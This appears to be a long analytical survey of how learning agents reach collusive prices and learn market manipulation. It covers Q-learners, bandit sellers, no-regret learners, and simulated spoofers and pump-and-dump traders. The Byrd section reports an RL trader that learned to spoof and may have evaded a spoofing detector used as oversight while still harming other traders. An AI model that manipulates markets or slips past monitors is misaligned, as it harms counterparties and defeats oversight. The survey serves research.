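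The estimate for the high price stays too optimistic because the sellers mostly charge it at the same time. To learn that it earns nothing against a low-priced rival, a seller would have to charge it repeatedly during a price war. Sometimes a seller does go back to 2 too early, earns nothing, and lowers its estimate by another tenth. If the estimate drops below 0.625, the high price no longer looks better however long the war lasts, and the pair stays at the competitive price.

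Frequent exploration has the same effect, and Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much is needed in another game. Two players each have 2 dollars and can keep them or put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always pays more. Q-learners can nevertheless settle into a pattern of mostly investing if the share of rounds with random exploration is below

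1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8, the threshold is two thirds, far more exploration than experimenters normally use. Below it, the outcome depends on the initial estimates. The proof assumes that both players start with the same estimates, but simulations without that assumption look similar.

The coupling disappears if each seller also updates its estimate for the price it did not charge, using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. During a price war, the estimate for 2 then falls towards zero, and neither seller has a reason to return to that price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found in simulations that prices were high with ordinary updating and competitive when sellers also updated the estimates for prices they had not charged.

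### Price experiments that coincide

Many sellers experiment with their own prices and ignore their rivals'. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) shows that this can lead two sellers to charge the monopoly price. In the paper's simulations, each seller sells 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price) and has no costs, so the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 in sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.03 if the rival makes the same change at the same time. When prices move together this way, a seller that sees only its own price concludes that demand is 0.48 − 0.3 × (own price), for which the best price is 0.48/0.6 = 0.80, the monopoly price.

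When both sellers charge 0.80, each earns 0.192, but either could earn 0.256 by cutting its price to 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.80. Each mistakenly keeps its price high because it has never experienced charging a low price while its rival charges a high one, not because any threat prevents it from cutting.

Their trials coincide because of the learning rule. The sellers use the upper confidence bound algorithm, which gives each price the score

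average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The seller always charges the price with the highest score, so it tries a neglected price again after a predictable time. Hansen and colleagues prove that with two prices and no randomness in demand, the sellers charge the same price as each other from the third round on, and the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

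In the two-price market above, suppose A charges 2 and B charges 0.5 in the first round, and they swap in the second. Each has now earned 0 at the high price and 1.25 at the low price. Their records are identical, so the algorithm chooses the same price for both in every later round. From then on, the high price earns each seller 1 and the low price 0.625, and these results eventually outweigh those of the first two rounds. Douglas and colleagues extend the result to other deterministic rules of this type in *Naive algorithmic collusion*.

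Randomness in demand breaks the pattern because it gives the sellers different records. In simulations with 91 prices and 2 million rounds, the median price was 0.75 with random profit shocks of at most 0.1, and 0.47 with shocks of up to 10. The two sellers' final prices were within a cent of each other in 69 percent of the low-noise runs and 3 percent of the high-noise runs. Randomizing the timing of the sellers' experiments kept prices even lower. When they charged a random price in 1 percent of rounds and otherwise the price with the best average record, prices stayed at about 0.41 at every noise level.

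The apparent conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza, whose learners also explore at random, probably arises because Hansen and colleagues' sellers average over their whole history. With this averaging, each trial of a rarely used price counts for more, and the estimate for that price goes out of date less easily.

However, independent experiments at the start do not always prevent high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that begin with independent random prices and then repeatedly fit a demand line to their own past prices and sales. With the demand formula above, suppose two sellers start around 0.30. Each at first correctly estimates how its own price affects its sales, and raises its price to about 0.37. Because both prices rose together, each seller's sales fell less than they would have if it had raised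 its price alone. Demand therefore looks less sensitive to price than it is, and both prices continue past 0.40.

With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices lead to high prices in this way. The main condition is that the two averages are fairly similar and on the same side of the competitive price. According to Baek and colleagues, two related studies found competitive prices when sellers kept adding independent random changes, which suggests that the variation has to continue for prices to be competitive.

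### A rival that makes no threats

In the two previous mechanisms, the sellers fail to find a profitable price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption, made by many economists, that high prices without threats must involve a failure of this kind.

The argument uses the concept of regret. A seller's regret after T rounds is the profit it would have made by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival actually charged, minus the profit it did make. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the rival does. Several standard learning methods have this guarantee.

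In a market where the cheaper seller serves everyone, costs are zero, and buyers pay at most 1, the competitive price is close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm. The other ignores the learner and draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The no-regret guarantee therefore leads it to charge about 0.5 almost always, for a profit of 0.25. The random seller makes the sale when its price is lower, which happens half the time at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

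The random seller can do better by choosing its probabilities well. In a market with 100 prices, the best probabilities make every price from 0.36 to 0.98 almost equally profitable for the learner, but 0.98 is slightly better, so the learner charges that. Each seller earns about 0.37, and the average price is about 74 percent of the monopoly price. The 74 percent figure is a numerical result for markets with up to 200 prices. The theorem covers any no-regret learner and any rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, but it guarantees both sellers only a small fixed fraction of the monopoly profit.

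Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that neither seller needs to be making a mistake. They consider learners with no swap regret, a stronger guarantee which means that the learner also could not have earned noticeably more by always charging some other price in place of one it used, for example 0.6 whenever it charged 0.8. Against such a learner, the other seller can draw its prices from a fixed set of probabilities and do very nearly as well as with any algorithm, including those that react to the learner. The learner also does nearly as well as possible against those probabilities, so the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium with prices near the monopoly level.

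Whether this arrangement is free of threats depends on how one defines a threat. A seller facing a price of 0.98 could earn 0.97 in that round by undercutting. Doing so every round doesn't pay, because the learner would adapt and lower its own price. This adjustment deters undercutting even though the learner isn't punishing anyone. The fixed seller must also care about later rounds, since it often charges far less than 0.97 to keep the learner's price up.

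The result depends on the sellers being different. When both use common no-regret algorithms that mostly choose whatever has done best on average so far, prices fall to the competitive level. Prices also fall to that level if both sellers have no swap regret. Other researchers have proposed this property as a definition of competitive behaviour by a single seller, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that algorithms can easily satisfy it. But if only one seller satisfies it, the price may not be competitive.

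### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations have different requirements, so an experimenter can change one feature of the sellers and see whether the high price survives.

| Explanation | Memory | Weight on the future | Exploration | High prices should disappear if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of a price war | At least the last round | More than about 0.39 for the monopoly price in the standard market | Enough to discover that cuts lead to price wars | Sellers cannot react to the past, or ignore future profit |
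| Spontaneous coupling | One estimate per price | None | Rare | Sellers also update estimates for prices they did not charge |
| Coinciding experiments | Own prices and results only | None, apart from the reason to experiment | Trials that coincide, or prices that drift together | Sellers account for the rival's price when estimating demand |
| No-regret learner with a fixed rival | The learner needs a record of the rival's prices or its own results; the rival needs nothing | The rival must value later rounds | The learner must keep adapting | Both sellers use common no-regret algorithms |

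If both sellers are still learning, forcing one to cut its price and watching how the other responds is less informative than it seems. In the table of rounds above, A cut its price, B cut in the next round, and both later returned to the high price. On a chart this looks like punishment and forgiveness, although neither seller remembers the other's prices. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that the outcome is indistinguishable from collusion under imperfect observation, as in Green and Porter's model.

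Switching off learning before the forced price cut removes this ambiguity for sellers without memory. Their estimates no longer change, so they keep charging the same price, and the cut is profitable for as long as it lasts. A seller that follows a trigger strategy, however, still responds to the cut.

For sellers with memory, a response to a price cut is not enough to establish the threat explanation, because a frozen rule might lower the price after a cut without making the cut unprofitable. The experimenter also has to calculate whether any sequence of cuts would be profitable. The sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues are difficult to classify because their memory and discount factor meet the requirements of the threat explanation, but their way of updating and exploring also meets those of coupling. Calvano and colleagues report a finite punishment after a cut, followed by a gradual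 return to the high price, but later audits dispute whether that response deters cuts.

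## Simulated traders that learned to manipulate

Spoofing works only on traders who react to the order book. Anyone who simulates it must therefore first decide how the background traders form their expectations, and that decision limits what a learning agent can discover.

### How a false bid changes a forecast

Several simulations use a rule called heuristic belief learning. A trader that follows it keeps a record of recent orders, estimates from them the chance that an order at each price will fill, and weighs that chance against the gain from a fill. For a buyer considering a bid at price P, three counts matter:

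- F, the number of bids at P or lower that filled (a bid at P would have filled too),
- S, the number of offers to sell at P or lower (a bid at P would have met them),
- R, the number of bids at P or higher that did not fill (a bid at P would have failed too).

The estimated chance of a fill is

f(P) = (F + S) / (F + S + R),

and the buyer picks the price that maximises (value of the share − P) × f(P). Sellers use the mirror image of this formula.

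An order that is still waiting counts as a partial failure, which grows with time. In the first market described below, it counts as a tenth of a failure after 20 time steps and as a full one after 200. Suppose a buyer values a share at 105, the best bid is 101, and a spoofer bids for 200 shares at 100. If each share counts separately, the false bid adds 20 failures after 20 steps, at every price up to 100. With made-up counts for the other orders, the buyer's calculation changes as follows:

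| Bid | F + S | R without spoof | Chance of fill | Expected gain | R with spoof | Chance of fill | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 3.00 | 22 | 8% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4.00 | 21 | 16% | 0.80 |
| 101 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 3.33 | 1 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 102 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 |

The buyer's best bid is 100 without the spoof and 101 with it, though the buyer still values the share at 105. The false bid makes low bids look very unlikely to trade. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace this effect through the formula in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. Other belief learners then record the higher bids, so the error can spread.

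### Who loses when somebody spoofs

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) put belief learners into a simulated market with a spoofer. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a journal article with the same main title. The market has 28 or 65 background traders, and each returns about every 200 steps in a 10,000-step session to buy or sell one share. The share's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and each trader receives only a noisy reading of it. Each trader also places its own private value on holding more or fewer shares.

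Some of the traders are belief learners. The others follow a rule economists call zero intelligence, in which they take their own valuation of the share and ask for a random margin on top. These traders do not use the order book to make forecasts, so a false bid cannot mislead them directly.

From step 1,000, the spoofer keeps a bid for 200 shares one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. The rest of the buy side holds only about 12 shares on average in markets with 28 traders and about 30 in markets with 65. The simulation lets the spoofer move its bid instantly whenever the best bid changes, so it never has to buy.

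Wang and colleagues ran each session twice, with and without the spoofer, and kept every trader's arrivals, valuations and readings the same, so any difference between the runs must come from the false bids. Prices rose in every market that contained belief learners, and rose more with 28 traders than with 65. Where belief learners outnumbered random traders, the rise tended to grow through the session because the belief learners kept seeing one another's inflated bids. Towards the end, the rise levelled off or shrank as traders accumulated their own readings of the underlying value.

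The welfare measure is surplus, the total that traders gain from exchanging shares they value differently. In the smaller market, belief learners together lost 184 units of surplus on average, while random traders gained 19 because they could sell at higher prices. In the larger market, belief learners lost 238 and random traders gained 40. The spoofer made no trades in these runs, so it captured none of the missing surplus. Surplus fell because the market was worse at moving shares to the traders who valued them most. The net loss was small, about 0.9 percent of the highest possible surplus in the smaller market and 0.5 percent in the larger. Wang and Wellman also found that prices tracked the underlying value less closely when a spoofer was present.

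To test whether spoofing is profitable, the researchers had the spoofer buy a share for less than 100,000, keep up the false bid for 1,000 steps, and sell when somebody bid more than 100,000. In the smaller market this earned 206.1 on average, against 201.8 for the same purchase and sale without the false bid. In the larger market the figures were 50.5 and 46.3. Spoofing reliably increased the profit, but only by 2 and 9 percent respectively, because most of the profit came from buying low and selling high in a market where the price tends to return to 100,000. A learning agent rewarded for profit in this market would receive only slightly more reward for spoofing, and random price movements would make the difference hard to detect.

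### Why belief learners persist

Traders who keep losing to a spoofer might be expected to stop reading the order book. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting the background traders choose among four versions of belief learning and seven of the random rule. They simulated many mixtures of strategies, estimated what each strategy earned in each mixture, and searched for equilibria, mixtures in which no trader could gain by switching. They did this for nine environments, which differ in how strongly the underlying value fluctuates and how noisy the traders' readings are. Some environments have more than one equilibrium, hence the ranges in this selection from the 65-trader market:

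| Fluctuations in value | Noise in readings | Belief learners without spoofing | Belief learners with spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 94% | 74–80% |
| Medium | Low | 57% | 41–50% |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% |
| High | Low | 37% | 0 or 29% |
| High | Medium | 32–37% | 0 |

Without spoofing, 16 of the 18 cases across both market sizes had an equilibrium that included belief learners, and with spoofing 14 did. Belief learning was most common where the value changed slowly and traders' own readings of it were poor, which is where other traders' orders are most informative.

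The surplus figures help to explain why spoofing survives. In the 28-trader market with low fluctuations and low noise, background traders shared a surplus of about 18,200 without spoofing and 18,076 with it. When the researchers removed belief learning from the list of strategies, the surplus was only 16,929. Traders therefore gained much more from the information in honest orders than they lost to the spoofer. Spoofing survives for the same reason in Williams and Skrzypacz's equilibrium model, where ignoring the order book is expensive. However, with 65 traders and very noisy readings, random traders on their own sometimes did slightly better than a mixed population.

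These equilibria depend on which strategies the traders can choose. When Wang and colleagues added belief learners that ignore all orders at the second-best price, where the false bids sit, spoofing no longer significantly reduced surplus. These traders still forecast almost as well, because the best prices carry most of the information. A spoofer could move its bids further down the order book, but they then had less effect on the price.

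An exchange can also intervene by hiding the best prices on each side of the order book. With one price level hidden and moderate fluctuations in value, three of the four equilibria contained no spoofing, whereas with a full book the spoofer always spoofed. When the value fluctuated strongly, the loss of information outweighed the protection against spoofing. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, studied exchanges that match orders in batches and found that spoofing could still be profitable there but had less effect than under continuous trading.

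### A spoofer that learns its selling price

The spoofers in these experiments follow fixed rules, but Gu and colleagues let one learn part of its strategy in a market with 12 belief learners, 12 random traders and a market maker. The market maker posts eight bids and eight offers at evenly spaced prices. The researchers created nine levels of liquidity (how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price) by varying the gap between neighboring prices and their distance from the share's estimated value.

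The spoofer arrives about every 50 steps. Each time, it places a false bid for 200 shares one tick below the best bid and offers one share for sale. The false bid is programmed, so the spoofer can learn to exploit the spoof through its selling price, but not to spoof. One version always asks for one tick more than the estimated value. A second uses the fixed margin that performed best in a search. The third uses a neural network, trained over 2,500 sessions, to choose a margin between 1 and 200 ticks from what it observes, including the best prices, the imbalance of the order book and the time left. Its reward is the change in the value of its cash and shares.

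All three versions made money at every level of liquidity. The learned and searched versions earned much more than the simple one, especially in illiquid markets, where they also caused substantial losses to belief learners. The best fixed margin was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. The spoofer did best by selling often for a small gain when there were many competing offers near the estimated value, but could wait for an inflated bid when there were few.

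The belief formula explains part of the protection that liquidity provides. The market maker's offers raise S, the count of cheap offers to sell, so a modest bid still looks likely to fill despite the false failures in R. The simple spoofer counteracted its own spoofing in the same way, because its cheap offers lowered the market price and left belief learners better off in many of the markets. The market maker also competes directly for buyers, because its offers fill before the spoofer's when bids rise.

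Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that liquidity favours spoofing, because it makes the spoofer's trades more likely to go through. Their grid has no market maker whose orders could offset a false bid, so Gu and colleagues' result is the better guide to markets where one is active. Slower spoofers also earned less, because they could not move their false bids in time and more of those bids filled. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that arrived every 50 steps earned 34.5 percent more than one that arrived about every 170 steps, and the difference was 12.6 percent in the least liquid market.

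Gu and colleagues compare markets with a spoofer to markets without one, so they do not show how much of the spoofer's profit came from the false bid and how much its offers would have earned alone. In Wang and colleagues' market, ordinary buying and selling produced nearly all of the profit.

### Byrd's market

Byrd's learning agent had more to learn, because it had to assemble the sequence of a spoof itself. His market contains 500 random traders, 500 value traders, and 10 order-book readers. The value traders buy when the price is below their own estimate of the share's value and sell when it is above. The order-book readers are fast programs that predict short-term price movements from the displayed orders. The experimental trader is faster still, with messages that reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, compared with 21 to 399 microseconds for the readers' messages.

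The trader is a Q-learner whose state consists of yes-or-no answers to seven questions:

- Does it hold shares?
- Did it buy them at a good price?
- Could it buy at a good price now?
- Would selling now reach its profit target?
- Would selling now exceed its maximum loss?
- Does it have unfilled orders?
- Has the market moved since it placed them?

The agent can buy at once, place a passive bid just below the market, renew that bid, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss at each sale, minus small fees.

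Before training any trader, Byrd wrote one honest rule and one spoofing rule using these states and actions. The honest rule earned $517 a day and the spoofing rule $48,627, so both kinds of behaviour were possible. He then trained a restricted learner, which could only buy at once, sell or do nothing, and an unrestricted learner with all six actions. Each learned for 10 market days and then traded for 10 more, and Byrd repeated this ten times. Two further learners had all six actions and guidance against spoofing. A neural network, the detector, scored each trader's recent actions from 0 (no resemblance to spoofing) to 1.

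| Trader | Own profit | Average order-book reader | Average value trader | Average random trader | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 517 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 | 0.000 |
| Restricted learner | 405 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner, bids of 1,500 shares | 120,997 | −546,697 | 2,068 | 7,732 | 0.755* |
| Unrestricted learner, bids of 2,500 shares | 61,764 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 | 0.755* |
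| Guided through its reward | 19,987 | −86,130 | 263 | 1,268 | 0.072 |
| Guided through its choice of action | 21,871 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 | 0.043 |

Profits are in dollars per day. The column for order-book readers leaves out the fastest of the ten, which Byrd reports separately. The asterisk marks an average over all the bid sizes he tested.

The restricted learner was a competent honest trader. It lost money on only 5 percent of days, and its average loss on those days was 195 dollars. The unrestricted learner earned up to 300 times as much, and its detector score of 0.755 was close to the hand-written spoofing rule's 0.842. Byrd concludes that it had learned to spoof without being instructed to.

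Byrd set the size of the passive bid, and it had a large effect on earnings. The unrestricted learner earned 23,644 dollars a day with bids of 750 shares, 120,997 with 1,500 and 61,764 with 2,500. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from false bids that filled by accident. Fabre and Challet describe accidental fills as a danger for real spoofers, while Wang and colleagues assume that they cannot happen in their market.

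The learner gained only a small part of what the order-book readers lost. Byrd's averages, multiplied by the number of traders in each class, sum to almost zero, so gains can be matched to losses. With bids of 1,500 shares, the ten readers together lost about $5.02 million a day. The learner gained $0.12 million of this, or 2.4 percent, and nearly all the rest went to random and value traders who were on the other side of the readers' mistaken trades. Rewarding the learner for its own profit therefore gave it a reason to cause losses about forty times its gain. Random traders also gained from spoofing in Wang and colleagues' market.

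### Two forms of guidance

Byrd built the detector first. He ran the market with a hand-coded spoofing program, recorded every trader's orders and cancellations, and split the records into runs of 20 actions. This gave 2.6 million examples, 3.2 percent of them from the spoofing program. He then trained a neural network to tell the spoofing examples from the rest. The final version uses only whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buying or selling side, not its price or size. In testing, a network of the chosen type raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing example.

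The first form of guidance, reward shaping, changes what the trader learns. When the trader closes a position at a profit, the program reduces the reward according to the detector's score:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − score).

A $1,000 profit after a sequence that scores 0.9 counts as only $100. The trader still keeps the full profit, but its Q-values rise much less, so it gradually chooses other sequences more often.

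Action reranking instead changes how the trader chooses. Byrd's learners pick each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the estimated value of that action. Before each choice, the program adds every possible action to the recent history in turn, asks the detector to score the result, and replaces Q by Q × (1 − score). Suppose a new passive bid has a Q-value of 2, doing nothing has a Q-value of 1, and these are the only options. The trader normally bids 73 percent of the time. If the bid would bring the score to 0.9 and doing nothing would leave it at zero, the bid's value drops to 0.2 and the trader bids 31 percent of the time. (The formula needs positive Q-values to work as intended. A negative value multiplied by a small number moves up towards zero, which makes a suspicious action more likely.)

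Both forms reduced the detector score by about 90% or more and eliminated the very large losses. Byrd compares the guided traders with the unrestricted learner using bids of 2,500 shares, and they earned about a third as much. They earned about a sixth as much as the unrestricted learner did with its most profitable bid size, but still around fifty times as much as the restricted learner.

### How much the learner discovered, and how much the guidance prevented

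The unrestricted learner's available actions already included each part of a spoof. One places a passive bid, another renews it close to the market, and a third cancels it. One of the seven questions is whether the market has moved since the trader placed its bid, which is when a spoofer should renew it. Byrd had also confirmed that a spoofing rule written with these parts would succeed. The learner still had to discover when to use each part, with a reward that arrives only at the sale, but it had at most 128 states and six actions to explore.

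The comparison with the restricted learner also does not isolate manipulation, because Byrd removed three actions at once (placing, renewing and cancelling a passive bid) and honest traders use them too. The restricted learner's low profit shows only that the unrestricted learner's extra profit depended on these actions. The evidence that the unrestricted learner used them to mislead comes from its detector score and from the losses of the traders who read the order book.

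The detector score is the weaker evidence of the two. Byrd labelled an example as spoofing if it came from his own program, so the network learned to recognise that program among a few kinds of simulated trader. Its score therefore measures only how closely a sequence resembles that program's activity. Knowing only whether each action was an order or a cancellation was almost enough to recognise the program, which suggests that the other simulated traders rarely cancelled in a similar way. Traders on real exchanges do, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95 percent of limit orders on Nasdaq.

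The order-book readers' losses cast doubt on the claim that the guided traders learned not to spoof. An average reader lost 1,776 dollars a day when the restricted learner was in the market and about 85,000 dollars when a guided trader was. The fastest reader earned 2,123 dollars a day alongside the restricted learner but lost more than 10,000 alongside either guided trader. Value traders went from small losses to gains. The unrestricted learner caused the same changes on a larger scale, and honest trading by one participant does not easily explain them.

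The guided traders may still have spoofed occasionally, or they may have found ways to mislead the readers that the detector does not recognise, such as mixing the same large bids with other actions. The size of a bid is what misleads the readers, but the detector does not measure it, so a trader that learned to avoid high scores had no reason to avoid large bids as such. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. One could test them by hiding the guided trader's bids from the readers and checking how much of its profit remains, much as Wang and colleagues ran each session with and without the false bids.

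Byrd acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high detector score and that guidance can prevent only behaviour the detector recognises. He recommends combining several detectors, and cites work by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman on manipulators that adapt to avoid detection.

### Manipulating a benchmark and a trend

Other simulated traders have learned to manipulate with orders meant to be filled. One target is a financial benchmark, a price or rate that determines payments on contracts outside the market. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $1,000 for every dollar in the day's average share price. The trader buys 200 shares at 50 cents more than they are worth, which loses $100 but raises the average by 20 cents. The contract then pays an extra $200, for a net profit of $100.

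Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman studied this kind of manipulation in an extended version of the market with random traders. Gu and colleagues describe the work as illustrating that deep reinforcement-learning agents, which use neural networks in place of a table, can find manipulative practices when their only goal is profit. An agent can manipulate in this way without deceiving anyone about supply and demand, as long as it has a payoff outside the market that depends on a price it can move.

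Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of trading strategies, discards those that earn least, and makes new ones by combining and altering the rest. His artificial market included trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm found a pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys to start a price rise, waits for others to buy, and then sells to them at the higher price. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had defined their investor's honest and manipulative moves in advance, whereas the pattern in Mizuta's market emerged from the reactions of the trend followers he had put there.

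### Repeated cycles of buying and selling

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained one large simulated institution to trade among 20,000 small investors. Each day, 70 percent of the small investors are more likely to buy if the price has risen over the past five days, and the rest trade at random. The price change depends on the square root of net demand. The price also drifts back towards a fixed value, closing about 1 percent of the gap per day.

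A small neural network sets how much the institution buys and sells each day. It can do both at once, which is wash trading, and the model is built so that this pushes the price up. An evolutionary search tuned the network's 530 parameters. In each of 800 rounds, it tried 40 variants, measured the institution's portfolio return over 2,000 trading days with each, and shifted the next round's variants towards those with higher returns.

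The trained institution repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for 26 days, bought and sold simultaneously for 38, sold gradually over 130, and waited 28 days for the price to recover. Across 20 test runs, it averaged 9 cycles and a return of 37.7 percent per run, or about 4 percent a year. The best run returned 51 percent. Buying and holding lost 33.4 percent, and simple rules that followed or opposed recent price movements lost between 1 and 4 percent.

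Zhou and colleagues then removed features of the market one at a time while keeping the trained network fixed. The return was 39.7 percent when wash trading had no effect on prices, compared with 36.7 percent for the full market in this set of tests. The return also changed little when they removed the daily limits on price changes, or the assumption that small investors react half as strongly while the institution is selling. The strategy evidently did not depend on any one of these features.

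More surprisingly, it hardly depended on the small investors. With the settings used, the institution's orders were about 140 times as large as the investors' combined response to a trend. In simplified equations for the same market, removing that response reduced the size of the price swings only from 2.27 to 2.17 percent. Retraining with weaker or stronger herding produced returns between 41 and 53 percent, with no clear relation to the strength of the herding. The institution seems to have profited mainly from the formula for price changes, as the agent of Tsaknaki and colleagues did, and much less from misleading the small investors.

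Zhou and colleagues describe the reward in the main text as the final portfolio return alone, and in the abstract they call the discovery of the cycles spontaneous. But in an appendix they compare this reward with one that added a bonus for completing cycles, which implies that some of the training used the bonus. Without the bonus, the institution still completed 6 to 11 cycles and made a realised profit of 51 percent, higher than the 43 percent it made with the bonus. So the cycles do not depend on the bonus, which Zhou and colleagues say only made the search faster.

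The claim in the title, that square-root impact is necessary, has less support. The researchers showed that self-sustaining cycles disappear when impact is linear, but only in the simplified equations, with a smooth trading rule in place of the network. They did not train an institution in a market with linear impact. They attribute the result to the price responding too weakly to small orders, which leaves open what a stronger linear response would do. The paper is also inconsistent about a market of small investors alone. The abstract describes it as always stable under linear impact, but a later section describes it as unstable when herding is moderately strong.

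Manipulation can be profitable without creating a self-sustaining cycle. In the simplified equations, such cycles appear only when the institution's capital exceeds about 1.3 percent on the paper's scale. Institutions trained with 1 percent still found profitable strategies, because a trader with a limited horizon can gain from a temporary price movement.

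## Simulated sellers that learned high prices

Two sellers can both gain at their buyers' expense, whereas a trader who manipulates a market gains at the expense of other traders. Researchers had seen simulated sellers gain together long before the study by Calvano and colleagues. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) let Q-learners choose how much to produce in a market where the price falls as total output rises. The firms generally produced less than competing firms would, which raised the price, though usually not to the monopoly level.

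Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but Calvano and colleagues point out that the firms held back even more output when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Such firms cannot deter each other with threats, so they may instead have failed to learn the most profitable policy. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked both how high their own sellers' prices were and whether those sellers could have earned more by cutting them.

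### The experiment with 15 prices

The experiment uses the standard market with two sellers and 15 prices, so each seller's table has 225 states and 3,375 cells. Every cell starts at the value its price would have if the rival always picked prices at random.

Calvano and colleagues combined each of 100 learning rates, from 0.025 to 0.25, with each of 100 speeds at which exploration fades, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. They looked closely at one combination, in which the learning rate was 0.15 and exploration faded slowly enough that a seller would visit each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

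A session ended once neither seller had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all sessions met the first condition, taking from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the sellers explored.

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination, and 85 percent for the one examined closely. In 28 percent of sessions both sellers settled on the same constant price, and in 37 percent they settled on two different constant prices. In the rest, prices ended up in repeating cycles, mostly two rounds long.

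Because the final rules are fixed, Calvano and colleagues could calculate the best possible reply to each one. In half of the sessions, both sellers were giving the best reply at the prices they charged. Across all sessions, sellers gave up an average of only 0.2 percent of the value they could have earned, often because the ideal price lay between two of the 15 available prices. The high prices therefore did not depend on large mistakes. The rules were less reliable elsewhere in the table, and almost never gave the best reply in all 225 states.

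### Patience, memory and other changes

If threats sustain the high prices, impatient sellers and sellers without memory should compete, and they nearly did. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the spacing of the prices alone can produce a gain of 12 percent. The gain rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. For sellers without memory, the gain was also only slightly above the level that the spacing explains.

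This result differs from Waltman and Kaymak's and supports the threat explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a seller without memory has 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375 and should make fewer mistakes for that reason alone.

Other changes to the market reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Standard market | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
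| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Small random shocks to demand | 80% |
| Larger random shocks to demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

Some of these declines occurred because both learning and collusion became harder. Adding a third seller enlarges the table to about 50,000 cells, and when Calvano and colleagues allowed more exploration to compensate, the profit gain with three sellers rose to about 75 percent. When costs were unequal, the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the gain. Maximising joint profit would have required that seller to sell less, so the pair earned less in total than they could have.

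### One forced price cut

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues made one seller in each pair lower its price for one round at the end of the session. The rival followed its learned rule throughout, and the seller that had cut its price returned to its own rule in the next round.

The most common shared price was 1.78. For pairs that had settled there, the average prices after a large and a small cut were approximately:

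| Round | Large cut: seller that cut | Large cut: rival | Small cut: seller that cut | Small cut: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Forced cut | 1.43 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| Next round | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Both prices then climbed gradually, and in most sessions the price war was over after five to seven rounds.

The demand formula shows why the small cut was unprofitable. The seller earns about 0.350 instead of 0.322 in the round of the cut, but only about 0.246 in the next, so one round of low prices already costs it more than twice what it gained. When Calvano and colleagues forced the cut that was most profitable in the short run, the seller's total discounted profit fell in more than 95 percent of cases. For pairs that started at 1.78, the average loss was 3 to 4 percent.

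Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment scheme. They emphasize the small cut, after which both sellers went below 1.66. If prices were merely drifting back to a resting point, they would not be expected to fall further first. The seller that made the cut also kept its own price low once it was free to choose, although its rival had charged 1.78 in the previous round. That makes sense if its table already reflects the rival's coming price cut. Across the learning settings, stronger responses to a cut also correlated with higher profits (0.76).

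The sellers learned rules closer to Abreu's than to Friedman's, though with a milder punishment and a slower recovery than Abreu's. None of them learned Friedman's permanent price war. While both sellers are still exploring, a random price would soon set off such a war, and it would last until further exploration happened to end it.

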